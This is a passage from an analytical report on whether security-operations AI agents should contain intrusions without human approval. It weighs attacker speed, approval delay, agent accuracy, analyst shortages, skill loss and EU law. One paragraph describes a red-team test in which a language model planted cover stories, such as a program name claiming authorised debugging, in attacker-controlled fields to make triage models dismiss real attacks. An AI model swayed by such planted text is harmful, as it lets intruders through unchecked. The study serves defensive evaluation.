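3. The approval step causes the delay, so containment would come in time without it.
4. The agent's verdicts are accurate enough to act on.
5. Companies should therefore let agents contain attacks without approval.

This argument applies even when reviewers are careful and unbiased, because suspending the accountant's account protects very little once the intruder has reached the payroll server. But each premise holds only for some attacks, some hours of the day or some actions.

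### How quickly intruders spread

The usual evidence for the first premise is breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised system to another. CrowdStrike introduced the measure in 2018 with an average of 1 hour and 58 minutes, according to *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026). The average was 48 minutes in the company's 2025 report. CrowdStrike (2026) put it at 29 minutes for attacks in 2025, with the fastest breakout taking 27 seconds. The company describes the drop from 48 to 29 minutes as a 65% increase in speed, or a 40% cut in time.

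The 29-minute average covers only "eCrime", which leaves out government spies. CrowdStrike measures from when the intruder gets in, which may be well before any alert. The average also leaves out intruders whom defenders catch on the first machine, because they never break out. Slow intruders are the easiest to catch this way, so the average probably overstates intruders' speed.

The 27-second figure comes from a single intrusion. SecurityBrief US's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) reports another single case, in which data began leaving the network within four minutes of the break-in. The fastest recorded time tends to fall as a company observes more intrusions, even if the typical intruder is no faster. A SOC that planned around a 27-second breakout would have to give up human approval, and probably also agents that investigate before acting.

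Other incident responders measure different intervals. Unit 42, the response team at Palo Alto Networks, measured the time from break-in to data theft. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's incident-response firm, gives a median dwell time, the time an intruder stays in a network before anyone notices.

| Figure | What it measures | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 29 minutes (average) | Break-in to movement onto a second system | CrowdStrike: criminal intrusions in 2025 |
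| 72 minutes | Break-in to data theft | Unit 42: its fastest cases |
| 22 seconds (median) | One group's break-in to a second group having access | Mandiant: 2025 cases with such a hand-off |
| 14 days (median) | Intruder's presence until someone notices | Mandiant: all its 2025 investigations |

These figures don't conflict, because an intruder can spread in half an hour and still go unnoticed for two weeks. Mandiant's median time to detection was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false pretences. The firm's cases probably overstate how long detection usually takes, because a company that stops an intruder in ten minutes has little reason to hire outside investigators. SANS cautions that the statistics in such reports reflect each firm's own view of the problem.

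The 22 seconds is the median time between one group breaking in and a second group getting access, not the time before a ransomware attack. In 2022 the median was more than eight hours. Kutscher (2026) explains in *M-Trends 2026* that the first group now often installs the second group's malware straight away. This gives the second group access almost at once, though Mandiant notes that it can choose when to use it. Only 9% of Mandiant's investigations followed this pattern, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Mandiant still advises SOCs to deal with minor malware alerts immediately, before anyone starts working inside the network by hand, which supports the case for speed.

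Attackers now use AI agents, which could make the 2025 averages obsolete. CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, said in September 2026 that there was "no gap left to measure", and the company is moving away from breakout time as a metric. Columbus describes an agent inside an Argentine healthcare organisation that changed tactics 29 seconds after security controls blocked it. Seventeen minutes later, it had taken five password hashes from the server that manages logins. Another agent completed an attack on an Amazon decoy system in 12 minutes and 42 seconds.

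*Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike tracked 26 agentic adversaries in 30 days. According to *Microsoft* (Coker, 2026), that company's annual threat report found that AI has cut the time for stealing data and moving between systems from days to minutes. CrowdStrike's average was already under two hours in 2018, so Microsoft is probably describing slower and more elaborate campaigns.

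Some attacks that use AI still take hours. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a Unit 42 case in which agents did weeks of work in less than a day. Rapid7 found that people still drive most of the attacks it tracks. That may change, since CrowdStrike counted three times as many AI-run intrusions in the second half of 2026 as in the first. The first premise is therefore true of many criminal attacks and is becoming true of more.

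### Where the time goes

CrowdStrike used to recommend detecting an intrusion in one minute, investigating it in ten and fixing it in sixty. That was fast enough when the average breakout took almost two hours. The average is now about half an hour, and Adam Meyers, who runs CrowdStrike's operations against attackers, told Columbus that the rule is "kind of dead".

The total delay has five parts: detection, investigation, waiting for a reviewer, reading and execution. Approval latency is the waiting plus the reading. The table uses invented times for the accountant's case, counted from the São Paulo login at 9:09. In the second column, the same login happens at 3:09 a.m., when the company has nobody on shift and has to wake an analyst at home.

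| Step | 9:09 a.m. | 3:09 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the alert appears | 4 min | 4 min |
| Investigation: the agent proposes a suspension | 7 min | 7 min |
| Waiting: an analyst opens the proposal | 7 min | 35 min |
| Reading: the analyst approves it | 4 min | 4 min |
| Execution: the login service suspends the account | 1 min | 1 min |
| Total with approval | 23 min | 51 min |
| Total without approval | 12 min | 12 min |

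Suppose the intruder takes 30 minutes to get from the accountant's account to another system. During the day, the analyst approves the suspension early enough to stop the intruder with seven minutes to spare. At night, the suspension comes 21 minutes too late, whereas an agent acting alone would have been 18 minutes early. The second premise therefore holds only at night. The difference between day and night comes entirely from waiting for the analyst, so having someone awake would help much more than shortening the prompt.

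The agent saves time even when a person has to approve its proposals. A seven-minute investigation is 68 minutes shorter than the 75-minute average that Prophet Security's respondents gave, and the daytime approval adds only 11 minutes.

A 30-minute average is not a deadline, because some intruders are much faster and others much slower. As a simple model, suppose that an intruder who has not yet spread is equally likely to do so in any given minute, and that the average is 30 minutes. The share who have spread after t minutes is then

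1 − e^(−t/30)

This gives a 33% chance that the intruder has spread after 12 minutes, 54% after 23 and 82% after 51. Approval raises the chance by about 21 percentage points by day and 49 at night. Without approval, a third of intruders would still spread before the suspension. Real breakout times may follow a different curve, but as long as they vary widely, daytime approval will let more intruders spread and automatic containment will sometimes come too late.

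Some intruders can take data from online services without moving to another system. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes one such criminal group, which the company calls SNARKY SPIDER, going from account takeover to data theft in under five minutes. In the accountant's case, the theft could be under way by 9:14, six minutes before the agent proposes anything. Suspending the account would still limit further theft, but breakout time would be the wrong measure of how quickly the company had to act.

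Organisations rarely publish how long each part of their response took. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a non-profit run by volunteers, did so after an attack in September 2026 carried out mostly by AI agents. Columbus reports that the institute took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to mount a first response and another nine hours to contain it. Detection took about 1% of the total time. The volunteers spent the 19-hour delay assembling a team and working out a plan, rather than waiting for someone to approve an action. An agent with authority to disconnect the server might have acted within the first hour, as might one person on call with the same authority.

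Many victims don't notice an attack in time for anyone to approve a response. Outsiders were the first to alert the victim in 48% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, and in 14% the outsider was the attacker. In ransomware cases, the attacker was the first to alert the victim 44% of the time. Removing an approval step would not have helped a company that had no containment proposal to approve. Some of these companies may have had an alert that a person or software dismissed, but faster containment would not have corrected that mistake either.

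### Why faster containment stopped fewer attacks

The fourth premise is that the agent's verdicts are good enough. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested automatic containment in a simulated 200-person company based on Google's published descriptions of its own systems. The scored part of the simulation lasted a day and a half and contained 73 attacks, along with harmless activity that resembled them.

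Detection software combined weak signals into 114 alerts. A language model read each alert, up to 25 of the events behind it and some background, such as the employee's role and usual working hours. It then returned a verdict of malicious, benign or in need of review, with a confidence score. Canale compared three ways of responding:

- **Human review:** a person reviews every alert, after a delay that depends on working hours.
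- **Automatic containment:** the software isolates the affected machine or account if the model says "malicious" with at least 80% confidence. It closes the alert if the model says "benign", and a person reviews the rest.
- **Stricter automatic containment:** the software follows the same rules but needs 95% confidence to isolate anything.

| | Human review | Automatic | Stricter automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
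| Attacks contained, of 73 | 32 | 17 | Not reported |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 min | 8.9 min | Not reported |
| Human reviews a day | 76 | 6 | Not reported |
| Automatic actions a day | None | 16 | 14 |
| Wrongful automatic actions a day | None | 2 | 1.3 |

Automatic containment was about three times as fast as human review but contained roughly half as many attacks. Neither policy could contain an attack that raised no alert, and the 114 alerts covered only 39 of the 73 attacks. Human review contained 32 of those 39. Canale does not explain the other seven, but some reviews may have come too late.

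When the automatic policy missed an attack, it was usually because the model had called it benign. Canale tested two models, and their "benign" verdicts left 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks with no open alert, enough to account for most or all of the 15-attack difference between the policies. Acting faster could not have helped with those attacks, because the model had already dismissed them.

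The comparison therefore changed two things at once, since the automatic policy removed human review from both closures and containment. Canale did not simulate a policy that isolates machines immediately on a confident "malicious" verdict and sends every other alert to a person. That policy would probably keep much of the speed and avoid most of the lost attacks. It would need about 60 reviews a day, assuming each of the 16 automatic actions replaces one of the 76 reviews.

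The two median times also describe different sets of attacks. The 8.9-minute median covers only the 17 attacks that the automatic policy contained, which may have been the most obvious ones. Detection probably accounts for much of that time, because the alert software alone took a median of four minutes to flag an attack, while the models returned answers within about six seconds.

Canale's simulated reviewer adds a delay but makes no mistakes, so the simulation overstates how well human review works. If reviewers missed 18% of attacks, as unaided analysts did in Bono's phishing trial, they would contain about 26 instead of 32, still well above 17. But a company of only 200 people would need 15 hours of review a day, for 76 reviews at twelve minutes each.

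Two of the 16 daily actions hit harmless activity, such as an engineer working on an outage, so about 88% were correct. That share would probably be much lower at a real company, because the simulation had about 49 attacks a day, or one for every four employees. If attacks were 100 times rarer and harmless activity stayed the same, the software would isolate about one real attacker a week and two innocent people or machines a day. Only 7% of its actions would then be correct. Requiring 95% confidence would not solve this, since it only reduced wrongful actions from 2 to 1.3 a day.

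An attacker can also influence the verdict. Canale had a language model write cover stories into fields that an intruder controls, such as the name of a program, and try again whenever the triage model kept the case open. In one successful attempt, it named a program to suggest that the engineering team had authorised a debugging session for an urgent fix. The smaller of the two triage models closed 19 of 46 attacks without a cover story and 56% of the rest within eight attempts. The larger model, Gemini 4, closed four of 28 without a cover story and 17% of the rest after one attempt, with no more in the next three.

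Canale's recommended system uses fixed rules to decide which alerts the model may close. Across three simulated periods, the system detected 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict. Gemini 4 wrongly dismissed none of the other 25, but it did dismiss four when Canale repeated the test on three new periods. Canale did not test automatic containment with this system and recommends it only for a narrow set of high-confidence cases where a mistake would do little harm.

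### When approval pays

A company can compare the harm that approval prevents with the harm it causes. For a proposed containment action, let

- p be the chance that the proposal is right,
- r the share of wrong proposals that the approver refuses,
- W the cost of carrying out a wrong proposal,
- q the added chance that a real attack spreads because of approval, and
- L the loss if it does.

Approval prevents harm when a proposal is wrong and the approver refuses it, which saves (1 − p)rW per proposal on average. It causes harm when the proposal is right and the attack spreads because of approval, at an average cost of pqL. Ignoring the cost of the approver's time, approval pays when

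(1 − p)rW > pqL

or, rearranged, when

W / L > pq / ((1 − p)r)

Suppose that 80% of proposals are right and that approvers refuse 46% of the wrong ones, as in Bono's trial. If q is 0.2, close to the daytime figure in the accountant's example, the right-hand side is 0.16 / 0.092, so W must exceed about 1.7L for approval to be worthwhile. At night, when q is 0.49, W must exceed about 4.3L.

Isolating an employee's laptop by mistake might cost $500 in lost work, while an attack that spreads from it might cost $50,000. W is then 1% of L, so approval costs more than it saves at any hour. Even during the day, it would save money only if about 2% or fewer of the proposals were right.

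A payment server is different because isolating it stops sales. Suppose a mistaken isolation would cost $400,000 and a spreading attack $200,000. W is then twice L, so approval is worthwhile by day but not at night. If the spreading attack would cost $2 million, approval would not be worthwhile at either time. Calling a server critical doesn't settle whether a person should approve its isolation, because a mistaken isolation and a spreading attack would both be expensive.

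The result depends heavily on how often the agent is right:

| Share of proposals that are right | W/L needed by day (q = 0.2) | W/L needed at night (q = 0.49) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8.3 | 20 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| 41% | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 7% | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The 41% comes from the earlier example of 1,014 alerts, in which at most 14 of the 34 containment proposals were right. The 7% is Canale's result adjusted for rarer attacks. At 7%, daytime approval is worthwhile even if a wrongful containment does only a thirtieth as much damage as a spreading attack. A company that knows its intruders' breakout time but not its agent's precision can't tell whether the speed argument applies to it.

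The approver's performance also matters. If approval fatigue reduced r from 0.46 to 0.2, W would have to exceed 4L during the day instead of 1.7L. If the approver accepts everything, r is zero and the approval step only adds delay. Approvers also refuse some correct proposals, as Bono's analysts did 12% of the time. If every such refusal let the attack spread, the daytime q in the accountant's example would rise from 0.21 to 0.26, and W would have to exceed 2.3L.

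A company can also change W. Wrongly isolating a laptop does much less harm if someone reconnects it after ten minutes than if it stays offline until morning. Letting the agent isolate the laptop immediately and having a person review the decision promptly would avoid the approval delay and limit the damage from a mistake. Pre-authorised actions and veto windows are other ways to speed up the response without giving the agent unlimited authority.

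Attacker speed is only an indirect reason to close alerts without human review. Analysts who are reading benign alerts have less time for urgent proposals, but no intruder benefits while a benign alert waits, and wrongly closing a real alert gives the intruder more time. The case for closing alerts without review therefore depends on how many analysts a company has and what else they could be doing.

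## The argument from staff shortage

Many SOCs have too few analysts to read all their alerts, let alone approve each step an agent takes. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, quotes Brett Candon of Dropzone AI, which sells an agent that investigates alerts, describing the problem as "too many alerts, not enough humans". Some people conclude that human approval has to be dropped, because companies can't hire enough analysts to check everything and an alert that nobody reads is worse than one a machine handles. This argument is much stronger for letting agents investigate alerts than for letting them suspend someone's account because of one.

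### The workforce gap

The best-known evidence of a shortage is the workforce gap that ISC2, a membership body that certifies security professionals, used to estimate each year. For 2024, it reported 5.5 million people working in security worldwide and a gap of 4.8 million, according to Security Management's *Mind the Gaps*.

ISC2 asked participants how many security staff their organisations needed to be properly secure, and subtracted the number already working. The gap therefore includes jobs that no employer has advertised or budgeted for. It also covers every kind of security work, so it doesn't show how many SOC analysts are missing.

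The estimate depends heavily on how many people respondents think they need. ISC2 put the total need at 9.5 million workers in 2023, and the 2024 figures add up to 10.3 million. Security Management's *Cyber Practitioners Look to Become More Strategic* reports that the workforce grew by only 0.1% over the same year. The gap rose by about a fifth, from 4 million to 4.8 million, almost entirely because respondents said they needed more people.

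ISC2 did not update its 2024 estimate of 4.8 million in its next study, *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), which surveyed 16,029 people. ISC2 explained that respondents now considered a lack of skills a bigger problem than a lack of staff. MeriTalk's *Cyber Experts Say They Need Skills More Than Headcount* notes that this was the first time ISC2 had declined to publish a figure.

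In 2025, about 62% of teams said they were short of staff, down from 67% in 2024. Another 34% said they had the right number of people, and 4% said they had too many.

### People, skills or budget

When ISC2 asked what caused skills shortages, 30% of respondents said they couldn't find people with the right skills, and 29% said they lacked the budget to hire enough people. Another 10% could find suitable people but couldn't afford them. In the previous year, 39% of respondents' organisations had frozen security hiring and 24% had laid off security staff. At organisations with at least 10,000 employees, those figures were 49% and 32%.

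A company that has frozen hiring may be short of analysts even if plenty are looking for work. An agent could still be its cheapest way to read more alerts. But the company would then be removing approval to save money, and it should compare an approver's salary with the damage from wrongful suspensions.

SANS also emphasises skills. In its 2025 workforce study of nearly 3,400 managers, 52% of security leaders said the problem was a lack of the right people rather than too few people. In *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), SANS reported that 60% of organisations said their teams lacked the right skills. SANS sells training and ISC2 sells certifications, so both benefit if employers worry about skills. ISC2's respondents most often wanted skills in AI (41%) and cloud security (36%). Only 22% named incident response and forensics, which are closer to a SOC analyst's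 work.

If the shortage is one of skill, the company needs people who can tell when an agent is wrong, so letting any spare employee approve the agent's actions won't solve the shortage.

Hiring data cast some doubt on a general staff shortage. CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026), from a US staffing firm, counted 235,786 US job adverts in the first nine months of 2026. That was 26.4% fewer than in the same months of 2025 and the lowest count for that period in four years. Zorz (2026), in *The cyber talent shortage?*, points out that 2025 was unusually strong and that the 2026 total is only about 4% below 2024.

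The drop is larger for the roles CyberSN classes as defence, which include the analysts who monitor security systems. Their share of adverts fell from 47.1% in 2023 to 41.5% in 2026, which works out to a fall from about 129,000 adverts to 98,000. The adverts alone don't show whether companies need fewer of these people, can't pay for them, or have given some of their work to software.

The consulting firm Accenture found a much more severe shortage in June 2026, with 46% of security positions vacant, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Cyber Talent Gap Widens as Hybrid Skill Demand Outpaces Supply* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the fall in job adverts unless many of the vacancies are in other countries or employers have stopped trying to fill them.

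### Alerts nobody reads

Three vendors have published surveys of how many alerts go unexamined. Dropzone's figures, from November 2026, appear in Kelly's article. Vectra AI (2026), which sells attack-detection software, surveyed 1,450 people. Channel Insider's *Vectra AI Report Warns AI Gains Aren’t Boosting Resilience* gives the main numbers, and BetaNews' *71 percent of organizations may have been breached and not know it* reports an earlier Vectra survey. Prophet Security's results appear in Kohgadai (2025), *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report*, and Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts*.

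| Survey | Respondents | Alerts a day | Share left, and the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropzone AI, November 2026 | — | — | 55% never investigated or validated |
| Vectra AI, February 2026 | 1,450 | 2,992 on average | 63% unaddressed |
| Vectra AI, earlier edition | Over 2,000 | 4,484 on average | 67% that analysts can't deal with |
| Prophet Security, August 2026 | 250 | Over 50 at nearly three-quarters of organisations, over 500 at more than a quarter | 28% uninvestigated |
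| Prophet Security, September 2025 | Nearly 300 | 960 on average | 40% not investigated |

All three companies sell products that promise to relieve overloaded teams. As Antipov notes, the Vectra survey's figures come from people's answers, not system logs. The answers also depend on wording, since one respondent might say an alert that an analyst glanced at and dismissed was "addressed", while another might say it was "not investigated". Dropzone found that only 2% of organisations fully investigate every alert, but many of the others may skip low-ranked alerts on purpose.

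The Vectra figures don't fit a simple shortage of reading time. A team that received 4,484 alerts a day and left 67% of them unaddressed dealt with about 1,480. At that pace, it would have left 51% when alerts fell to 2,992. Respondents reported leaving 63%, which means they dealt with only about 1,110, though the two surveys may have reached different kinds of company. Techzine reports that the hours spent on triage hadn't fallen.

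In Prophet Security's 2026 survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert nobody investigated had later become a serious incident. Such incidents could still be rare relative to the number of skipped alerts. A company that receives 100 alerts a day and skips 28% of them skips about 10,000 a year, and a respondent needs only one serious incident among them to answer yes.

### What investigation saves and what approval costs

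The SOC described earlier gets 1,014 alerts a day. If it leaves 55% unread, as in Dropzone's survey, and a person needs twelve minutes to check an alert, checking the remaining 558 would take 112 hours a day, or 14 eight-hour shifts. Few companies would pay for that, so there is a good case for having an agent investigate the unread alerts.

Approving containment takes far less time because few alerts lead to a containment proposal. The table assumes that the agent investigates all 1,014 alerts, catches every attack and proposes containment whenever it judges an alert malicious.

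| Harmless alerts the agent calls malicious | Proposals a day | Time to check them | Wrongful containments a day if nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 | 7 hours | 20 |
| 10% | 114 | 23 hours | 100 |
| 26.6%, as with Amazon's agent | 280 | 56 hours | 266 |

With the most accurate of these agents, one analyst could check every proposal in a shift. The agent saves 112 hours of reading a day, and dropping approval would save another seven. Dropping approval would save more time with a less accurate agent, but it would also cause far more wrongful containments.

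The share of alerts that need a decision varies. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that alerts related to companies' own use of AI rose 685% between February and June 2026, and that 5.8% of them were genuine risks. At that rate, 1,014 alerts would include 59 genuine risks. Checking a containment proposal for each would take about 12 hours in total, though many probably wouldn't need containment.

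The bigger cost of approval is having someone available at all hours. Covering one position all week takes 168 hours, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and sick leave. With 34 proposals a day, the person on duty would receive one every 42 minutes on average. A small company can't justify four salaries for that, so the staffing argument for letting the agent act alone is much stronger at night than during the day. The company could require approval only during the day, or pay a provider whose analysts cover many clients at once.

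Agents also create work. About two-thirds of the participants in a study by ISC2 (2026) said they were spending more time deciding when to trust or act on AI output. If an agent makes it possible to read every alert, a company may choose to generate more alerts. Two in five of Prophet Security's respondents had disabled a detection rule, or considered it, because they couldn't keep up. Turning disabled rules back on could catch more attacks, but it would also produce more proposals to approve.

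### When a machine is better than nobody

If the SOC chooses at random which alerts to leave unread, those alerts contain about eight of the day's 14 attacks. An agent that misses 40% of attacks, like the best of the standard methods that Tsegai and colleagues tested, would still find about five of the eight that analysts would otherwise miss.

The analysts read the other 456 alerts, which contain about six attacks. If they miss 18% of them, as the unaided analysts did in Bono's trial, they find about five. Having the agent read the remaining alerts therefore raises the total from about five attacks a day to about ten. Giving the agent all the alerts and removing the analysts would lower the total to about eight.

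If the agent missed only 3%, the order would reverse, with the agent alone finding nearly 14 attacks and the combination about 13. The rates come from different kinds of alert, so the totals are only illustrative. But a shortage of analysts is a reason to use an agent on alerts that nobody reads. A company that wants to replace analysts on the alerts they do read also needs evidence that its agent misses fewer attacks than they do.

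Containment is different because an unread harmless alert does no harm. About 550 of the 558 unread alerts are harmless. If an agent judged 2% of those malicious and acted without approval, it would wrongly lock out about 11 people or machines a day. Whether that is worse than missing the attacks among the unread alerts depends on how much harm each mistake does, as in the argument from attacker speed.

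### Capacity gained and skill lost

Swimlane, which sells security automation, polled 500 security professionals and leaders at US and UK organisations that use AI. Muncaster (2026) reports in *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* that 47% named greater capacity as one of AI's two biggest effects, and 35% said they had more time for complex threats. But 24% said AI had limited their ability to build skills.

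Ninety-two percent of the respondents said they could recognise an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation. Analysts in Bono's trial who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the attacks it had wrongly cleared. The trial tested different people on a specific task, but its result is a reason not to treat the respondents' confidence as proof of skill.

A manager also could not tell from job satisfaction that some analysts had stopped learning. Overall, 88% said AI had improved their job satisfaction, and the figure was almost the same for those who said AI helped them build skills and those who said it held them back. The 24% may be too low, since people who have always worked with an agent have little to compare it with.

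Of the respondents, 47% expected AI to make it harder to enter the profession. Most of these expected employers to demand more of beginners, and the rest expected junior analysts to have fewer chances to gain experience. According to Prophet Security's *SOC Analyst Career Path*, employers used to expect only senior staff to read an investigation and spot what was missed, but now they expect it of beginners, because the AI does the routine work.

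### Where future reviewers come from

Analysts have traditionally learned to judge investigations by doing hundreds of them. If an agent takes over that work, a company can hire fewer junior analysts, and fewer people will later have the experience to judge the agent's work. The company will then be short of qualified approvers and will have another reason to stop requiring human approval.

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) quotes a 1983 paper on automation by Lisanne Bainbridge, who warned that people who had once done a job by hand could use their skills to supervise a machine, but later generations would lack those skills.

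Student analysts at the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied worked 10 to 20 hours a week for one to two years, or roughly 500 to 2,000 hours, which gives an idea of how much practice is involved. The SOC gave its agent only to people who already had experience. This lets beginners learn by hand first, but it means the study can't show how someone who starts with the agent develops.

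The damage would take years to appear. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a SOC has 12 senior analysts, two leave each year, and a junior takes three years to replace one. The SOC must hire two juniors a year to stay level. If it stops hiring them, it saves money at once, and the juniors already there fill the senior vacancies for three years. After that it loses two seniors a year, and six years after the decision it has half as many. In 2025, vendors began selling agents that close alerts, so even a serious effect on senior staff would barely be visible by the end of 2026. Agents might also improve enough during those six years that the SOC needs fewer reviewers.

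Hiring data give the idea some early support. SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026) reports that senior-titled security roles in the G7 countries grew by 65% while junior ones grew by 5.9%. CyberSN classed only 7.3% of US adverts for defence roles as entry level, compared with 24.1% in governance, risk and compliance. Beginners can still enter security, but it may be through audit work that gives little practice in recognising intruders. These figures do not show that agents caused the difference, since companies short of money also tend to hire fewer beginners.

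Companies have another reason not to train people. Only 66% of ISC2's respondents thought they would likely still be with their employer in two years. A company that trains a junior analyst may therefore lose them to another employer by the time they are senior, and each company may hope to hire people others have trained.

Gartner, a research firm, predicts that a third of senior SOC roles will be vacant by 2028, according to Security MEA's *Security Skills Gap to Leave One-Third of Senior Roles Vacant by 2028*. Gartner also expects 75% of SOC teams to lose some of their basic analysis skills by 2030, according to The Nation's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?*. Both are forecasts, so they add little to the evidence.

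The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from a study of experienced doctors who used AI during colonoscopies to find growths that can turn into cancer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that after they began using it routinely, their detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The paper calls the evidence contested, and because the study had no random assignment, something else may have caused the drop. The study also didn't test beginners. A junior analyst who relies on AI might never acquire the skills of the job, which could be worse than losing them later.

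There is also a good argument that much junior work teaches very little. At the university SOC, analysts spent much of each shift copying values between browser tabs and only a small part of it judging alerts. If an agent did the copying, a junior could judge several cases in the time one used to take. Muncaster also cites a 2025 report by the security vendor Abnormal AI, in which 44% of SOCs were planning to move Tier 1 analysts into more senior roles and 73% of analysts said manual or reactive work was stalling their careers.

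But searching by hand also teaches an analyst where evidence is kept and what a missing log looks like. Someone who has only read finished reports may not think of a search that the agent failed to run. The net effect probably depends on whether junior analysts must reach their own verdict before they see the agent's. No published study has compared learning by hand search with learning from an agent's reports in a SOC.

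### Training with AI

AI could also provide some of the practice it takes away. *EduSOC* (2026) presents a simulated SOC in which students investigate alerts and exchange messages with AI characters playing other teams. Small groups used it with an instructor for about 90 minutes, and students took a ten-question multiple-choice test of their knowledge before and after. Because the study had no control group, it can't separate the simulator's effect from the instructor's, and the questions don't test whether a student can catch an agent's mistake.

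Härer (2026), in *Model-Based Authoring of SOC Simulation Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*, uses a language model to write parts of such exercises. A separate model of the incident keeps the alerts, evidence and questions consistent. The example exercise follows an attack from a phishing email to ransomware, with seven alerts and 12 tasks for the learner. Härer checked that the software detected inconsistencies he had planted, but did not test whether students learned from the exercises.

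Simulated cases have a clear advantage over real ones because the instructor knows the answer. A junior analyst who wrongly closes a real alert may never learn of the mistake. In an exercise, they can learn within minutes that an intruder set up the forwarding rule in an accountant's mailbox.

Junior analysts may most need to practise reasoning, rather than any particular tool. *Toss If Perishable* (2026), an ethnographic study of SOC training, reports that senior analysts found critical thinking lacking in junior colleagues, and it uses scenarios to teach that skill. The researchers could observe and interview their trainees only for short periods, so they offer little evidence on whether the skill lasts.

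Ninety minutes in a simulator is also a poor substitute for 500 hours of triage. A quarter of ISC2's respondents said their teams lacked the time or resources to train staff. An agent that takes over the unread alerts could free some time for training, provided the company doesn't use the savings to cut junior jobs.

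## Law, audit and cyber insurance

A company that wants its agent to suspend accounts without human approval also has to satisfy regulators, auditors and its insurer. Any of them might require a person to approve containment, or might require only that someone be accountable for it and keep records. They might instead require the company to act quickly, and waiting for approval can slow it down. The main European and US laws mostly require accountability and speed. The clearest calls for approval come from government guidance, most of which is voluntary.

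### Does the EU AI Act apply?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. The article does not generally require a person to approve each action, so an agent that suspends accounts by itself could comply if a trained analyst watches it and can halt it. The Act requires explicit approval only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

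Most SOC agents are probably not high-risk. According to the European Commission, a system can become high-risk through EU product law if it meets two conditions: it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. Cloud software that investigates logins would rarely meet either condition.

A system can also be high-risk under the Act because of its use, for example as a safety component in water or electricity supply or in critical digital infrastructure. But recital 55, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes". Recitals guide how courts read a law but are not rules themselves. The word "solely" also means the exclusion would not cover an agent that both hunts intruders at a water company and shuts off pumps when the pressure looks dangerous.

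European Union lawmakers narrowed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. However, the amended definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site that tracks the EU AI Act, also covers components whose failure endangers people or property. An agent that could wrongly isolate a hospital's control systems might meet that definition, although recital 55 suggests it would not.

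Security software built into a device is a harder case. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes a document in which the Commission expected AI-based security components in internet-connected devices to count as high-risk. The report is undated and appears to predate the new definition, so it is weak evidence of the current position.

An agent can also become high-risk if the employer uses its findings to evaluate workers' behaviour or inform decisions to dismiss them. For example, the accountant's employer might feed the agent's verdicts into software that recommends disciplinary action. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the Commission's draft would treat linked systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, so the employer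 could not avoid the rules by buying the two parts separately.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not yet bind SOCs. It was due to take effect for listed uses in August 2026, but the July regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor that replaced its agent's language model after the deadline might therefore lose the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

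### When a lockout is a decision about a person

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If the agent suspends the accountant without asking for approval, the decision is solely automated, even if a manager pre-authorised such suspensions in March.

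Whether the effect is significant depends on what the person needs the account for. Losing work email for 100 minutes is probably not significant, but a driver who loses the app account that provides all their work has a stronger case. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in favour of Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated over suspected fraud. It found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

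In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, an AI agent's verdict could count as an automated decision even if an analyst clicks "approve".

Article 22 would still not require a company to approve every suspension in advance. It allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that another law authorises with safeguards. A GDPR recital mentions laws that authorise such decisions to keep a service secure. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person must be able to contest the decision and have a human intervene, but this can happen after the suspension. For many lockouts, a help desk that can restore the account quickly would therefore help the company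 comply more than a hasty approval would.

These rules may change. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported on 1 July that a separate package of amendments to the GDPR and to NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law, was still going through the legislative process.

### Laws on handling incidents

In the EU, NIS2 sets duties for handling attacks, as does DORA for the financial sector. New York's financial regulator has a comparable rule, Part 500.

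| | NIS2 | DORA | New York's Part 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
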